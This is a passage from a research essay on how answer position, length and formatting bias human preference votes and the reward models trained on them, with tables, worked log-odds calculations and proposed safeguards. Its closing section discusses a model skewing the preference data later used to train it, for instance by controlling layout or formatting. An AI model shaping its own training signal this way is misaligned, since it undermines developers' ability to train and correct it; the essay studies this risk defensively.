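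Outsiders would need to see the instructions to detect that annotators were steered toward a chosen rule. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) compares preference collection to survey research and finds that developers fall short of that field's established standards and disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate the result. Training records usually leave out the question annotators were asked and the examples they practised on.

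## How far control of presentation could tilt training data

Control over how answers appear could have almost no effect on votes or could decide most of them, depending on the task. The table shows the main cases on one scale where the published figures allow it. For position, the number is the shift toward the favoured place. For length and bold, it is the change associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the feature, unless otherwise noted.

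| Study | What varied | Who judged | Shift in log-odds | Causal evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4's label shown in advance or not | Annotators | 1.9 to 2.3 | Yes |
| Chi and colleagues | Code suggestion on top or below | Programmers at work | 1.5 to 1.8 | Yes, random order |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A score shown beside each route | Screened participants | 0.9 to 1.2 | Partly, the groups saw different routes |
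| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Longer or shorter rewrite of one answer | Crowd workers | −0.7 for the longer one | Partly, rewriting changes content |
| Wu and Aji | Long answer with major errors against a short correct one | Crowd workers | 0.3 for the flawed one | Yes, for the two versions as wholes |
| LMSYS | Length | Chatbot Arena voters | 0.25 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | First or second answer | Paid annotators | 0.13 | No, the second answers may have been better |
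| Zilinskas and colleagues | Bold type | Compar:IA voters | 0.10 | No |
| Ai and colleagues | Left or right | Annotators | 0.03 | Yes, random sides |
| Palta and colleagues | Arguments for and against an answer | Crowd workers | None, they gave ratings | Yes, for the direction of the argument |
| Wu | Rejected answer shown as the chosen one | Crowd workers | None, the vote was already recorded | Yes, for the 91% who did not object |

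The figures from Schroeder and colleagues and from Bharadwaj and colleagues are based on majority verdicts, so they exaggerate the shift in a single person's vote. The table omits Compar:IA's even split between answers A and B because those labels may not show which side of the screen each answer appeared on.

### Why the effects differ so much

Effort explains part of the range. A programmer using Copilot Arena in the middle of a line can take the top suggestion with a familiar key, but has to interrupt the work to compare the two. HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators were paid to compare, and choosing the second answer took no more work than choosing the first. The lack of a tie option is probably not the main reason for Copilot Arena's larger gap. Its users had to take one suggestion or keep typing when both seemed equally good, but HelpSteer2-Preference didn't allow ties either, and its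 gap was less than a tenth as large.

Position also matters more when the answers are close, and Copilot Arena's suggestions often were. In its first leaderboard, the best model scored 1074 and the worst 962. That 112-point gap is about 0.64 in log-odds, less than half the effect of being on top. Position shrinks the measured gap, but correcting for a constant effect of 1.5 would widen it to only about 1.0. Length mattered much less than position in Copilot Arena too. When Chi and colleagues added style terms to their ranking, the coefficient for length was 0.21, close to Chatbot Arena's.

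The third factor is what annotators can check. The annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study labeled themes that are partly a matter of interpretation, so they had little to check GPT-4's suggestions against. In Beck and colleagues' study, people corrected most suggested figures that looked like typing mistakes but missed most errors they could catch only by applying a definition.

The Compar:IA votes give weaker support to this idea. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 64% higher odds of winning on politics, 44% on law and 36% on health, compared with 17% on business and 15% on education. People may rely more on appearance when they can't easily tell which response is right, although the figure for science and technology was only 21%, and lay readers can't easily check those answers either. The estimates for subjects with less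 data also have wide margins of error.

### What the favoured place is worth

Suppose an answer would win 30% of comparisons if position made no difference. Its log-odds of winning would be ln(0.30 / 0.70), or −0.85. If position caused the whole gap in HelpSteer2-Preference, putting the answer in the favoured position would add 0.13 to its log-odds, raising them to −0.72 and its chance of winning to 33%.

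Copilot Arena's push of 1.5 would raise the log-odds to 0.67, and the answer would win 66% of the time. On the other reading of the Copilot Arena data, 64% of votes go to the top suggestion without any comparison, and the answer wins 30% of the rest:

0.64 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.75

The later figure of 86% for the top suggestion would make these results 72% and 80%.

| Placement of the 30% answer | HelpSteer2-Preference | Copilot Arena, constant push | Copilot Arena, votes without comparison |
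|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the favoured place | 33% | 66% | 75% |
| Random | 30% | 37% | 43% |
| Always in the other place | 27% | 9% | 11% |

Placement matters most for training when it turns a losing answer into a winner, because the reward model then ranks the two answers in the wrong order. A push of 0.13 can do this only for answers that would otherwise win at least 47% of the time. A push of 1.5 lowers that threshold to 18%. If voters don't compare the answers in 64% of votes, placement can make even an answer that nobody would choose after reading both win most of its contests.

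Random placement removes the average tilt and so prevents this, but it weakens the signal, as the middle row of the table shows. On the first reading, the 30% answer wins 37% of the time, and showing that it and its rival are not equally good takes about two and a half times as many votes. On the second reading, it wins 43% of the time, and showing the difference takes nearly eight times as many.

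Besides requiring more votes, a strong position effect could leave a reward model more dependent on answer length, even when the order is random. If 64% of votes involve no comparison, random order affects the data in the same way as reversing 32% of the labels at random. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. A model can easily learn to use length, so it may still do so when noise hides subtler qualities.

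### How layout gets into a reward model

Most reward models see only the text of the prompt and answer, so they average over the places in which people saw it. Let d be the log-odds that A beats B without a position effect, γ the push toward the favoured place, and π the chance that A gets that place, given what the two texts are like. Then

P(A beats B) = π × σ(d + γ) + (1 − π) × σ(d − γ)

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability. When γ is small, the log-odds that the reward model learns are approximately

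d + γ(2π − 1)

If π is one half regardless of the texts, the second term is zero. Layout therefore shifts the learned scores toward one kind of answer only when placement is linked to the text. Random placement does not remove a preference for bold type, because that preference is already part of d.

The link can arise by accident. Imagine an interface that puts whichever answer finishes first on top. Short answers tend to finish first, so suppose the shorter one gets the top place 60% of the time. With Copilot Arena's position effect, the shorter of two equally good answers wins

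0.60 × 82% + 0.40 × 18% = 56.4%

of the time. That is a shift of 0.26 toward short answers, about as large as Chatbot Arena's coefficient for length but in the opposite direction. Even a 55% share of the top place would produce a shift of 0.13, the whole of the HelpSteer2-Preference gap. With a position effect as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, a 60% share would shift the log-odds by less than 0.03.

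Reward models that read both answers together, like one of Wang and colleagues', are an exception, because they can learn a position effect directly.

Whoever controls the interface can also affect which votes are collected. Chi and colleagues found that programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion when they had waited longer for the pair. The team therefore favoured pairs of models that responded quickly, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. They kept enough variety to compare all the models. A system that chose pairs only for speed would collect little data on slow models, and randomizing the order of responses could not make up for the missing comparisons.

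The same experiment shows why apparent layout effects need checking. In Chi and colleagues' style-adjusted ranking, slower models seemed to do slightly worse (the coefficient was −0.17, with a margin of error that just reached zero). Users saw both suggestions at the same time, so they could not have been reacting to one model's delay. Either the slower models' code was slightly less appealing or the result was due to chance.

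### A format preference from less than 1% of the data

A reward model can learn a formatting bias from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and removed the examples that contained bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except that one used bold type or a list, and labeled the formatted answer the winner. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs per format, which also differed only in format.

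| Share of added pairs | Prefers the version with a list | Share of added pairs | Prefers the version with bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | None | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 0.14% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 0.35% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 0.70% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – | – |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. For lists, most of the change came from the first hundred or so pairs. The preference for bold grew slowly at first, then rose sharply.

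These percentages measure how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher, but not by how much. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny difference in score decides the result, so a model that scores the version with a list higher 77.5% of the time in this test might still score a good answer without a list above a bad answer with one.

The added pairs were also unusually clear evidence, because the researchers set the labels themselves, made the format win every time, and had removed the examples that might have taught the model otherwise. Human votes would be much more mixed. Suppose a platform always put the answer with a list in the favoured position, in pairs that were otherwise equal. With Copilot Arena's position effect, the list would win 82% of the time and lose 18%. The platform would have to do this in about 1.1% of all pairs to produce the same surplus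 of wins for lists as 0.7% of one-sided pairs. With a position effect of 0.13, it would need about 11%. These are rough equivalents, since mixed votes may affect a reward model differently from a smaller number that all agree.

Training on the reward model can enlarge a small preference. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a language model learned from pairs of its own answers that the reward model had ranked. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves and includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, if having a list raises an answer's score by Δ and nothing else changes, fully optimized training multiplies the odds that the model uses a list by

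e^(Δ / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that setting, a tilt of only 0.13 would multiply the odds by 3.7, and a model that used lists in 20% of its answers would end up using them in 48%. Actual training often stops well short of this, and the calculation assumes the tilt is the same for every prompt.

The effect at least had the same direction across the experiments. The language model already used a lot of bold and lists, and DPO increased both, even with the reward model that had seen no added pairs. The increase was larger when the team repeated a cycle in which the model wrote new answers, the reward model ranked them, and the model was trained again. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used these formats about as much as one trained on all 60,000 at once, and further rounds increased their use. Changing the format is easier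 than improving the content, so repeated training can exploit a format preference quickly.

Removing the formatted examples from the data is a poor remedy. In one test, this removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy on a set of hard chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that gives each answer two scores. Training pushes one score to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, and developers use only the second. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to about 54%, with little or no loss on the benchmarks. Like style control, this method discards whatever real help the formatting gave readers.

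### Tilted from what?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded choices don't reflect a stable preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on. People also form opinions on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. If an annotator has no view until asked to choose, there may be no original preference for the layout to distort, although the word "tilt" suggests there was one.

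Their clearest example comes from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and another 32% reflected a view formed on the spot. These percentages cover only ratings already known to conflict, and they depend on the team's own classification. Ratings on a 100-point scale may also vary more than choices between two answers.

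In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, so their inconsistency did not simply average out.

One reply is that a weak preference can still be real. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that 75%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for views that depend on which legitimate considerations come to mind. They reject it when the person has no preference, or when the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as presentation order.

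Researchers can measure a shift between two displays whether or not raters had a settled view. If A wins 60% of votes when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the order changed the outcome. Position has a natural neutral point, the average over both orders, which is what "30% on merit" means in the estimate above. Surface style has no such point because every answer has some length and format. Researchers can show that bold type wins votes, but they can't say how much bold a neutral answer would contain.

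Control of layout also has more influence when annotators have no preference, because they may choose whichever answer the interface makes easiest to select. Annotators who strongly prefer one answer will usually choose it in either position.

### What the estimate leaves out

The separate effects may not be additive. Zilinskas and colleagues tested ten combinations of formatting features, such as bold with headings, and found no clear effect beyond those of the individual features. Adding log-odds therefore seems reasonable for formatting, provided the analyst estimates the features' effects together. Position and style are less likely to combine this way. If 64% of people take the top suggestion without comparing, better formatting in the bottom one can influence only the other 36%. None of the studies in the table measured position and style together.

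Annotators may also adapt to how a system orders suggestions. The 82% comes from an interface that ordered them randomly, so being on top carried no information about quality. Programmers might start checking the other suggestion if a system regularly put the worse one on top. If it usually put the better one there, they might check even less, and occasional bad placements would then do more damage. In experiments cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants also changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

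The largest assumption is that the system being trained sets the layout. In the studies compared here, researchers or fixed software set it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that the text a model produces can skew the preference data later used to train it. To skew the data through layout, a model would also need to be able to do something like choose the order of its own suggestions or write the page on which people compare them. A chat model that only returns text to someone else's interface has full control over its headings and bold type but none over where its response appears.

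The basic safeguards take little work. A separate program, which the model can't influence, should randomly assign the position of each response. The platform should log what each annotator saw, including order, timing and any notes, and keep that log with the votes. With random order and a log, about ten votes are enough to detect an effect as large as Copilot Arena's, while detecting an effect of 0.13 takes more than 900 votes. The platform can also show a small share of pairs again with the order reversed. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items where full checks would cost too much. To test the effect of surface style, developers would instead need to show people the same content in different formats.
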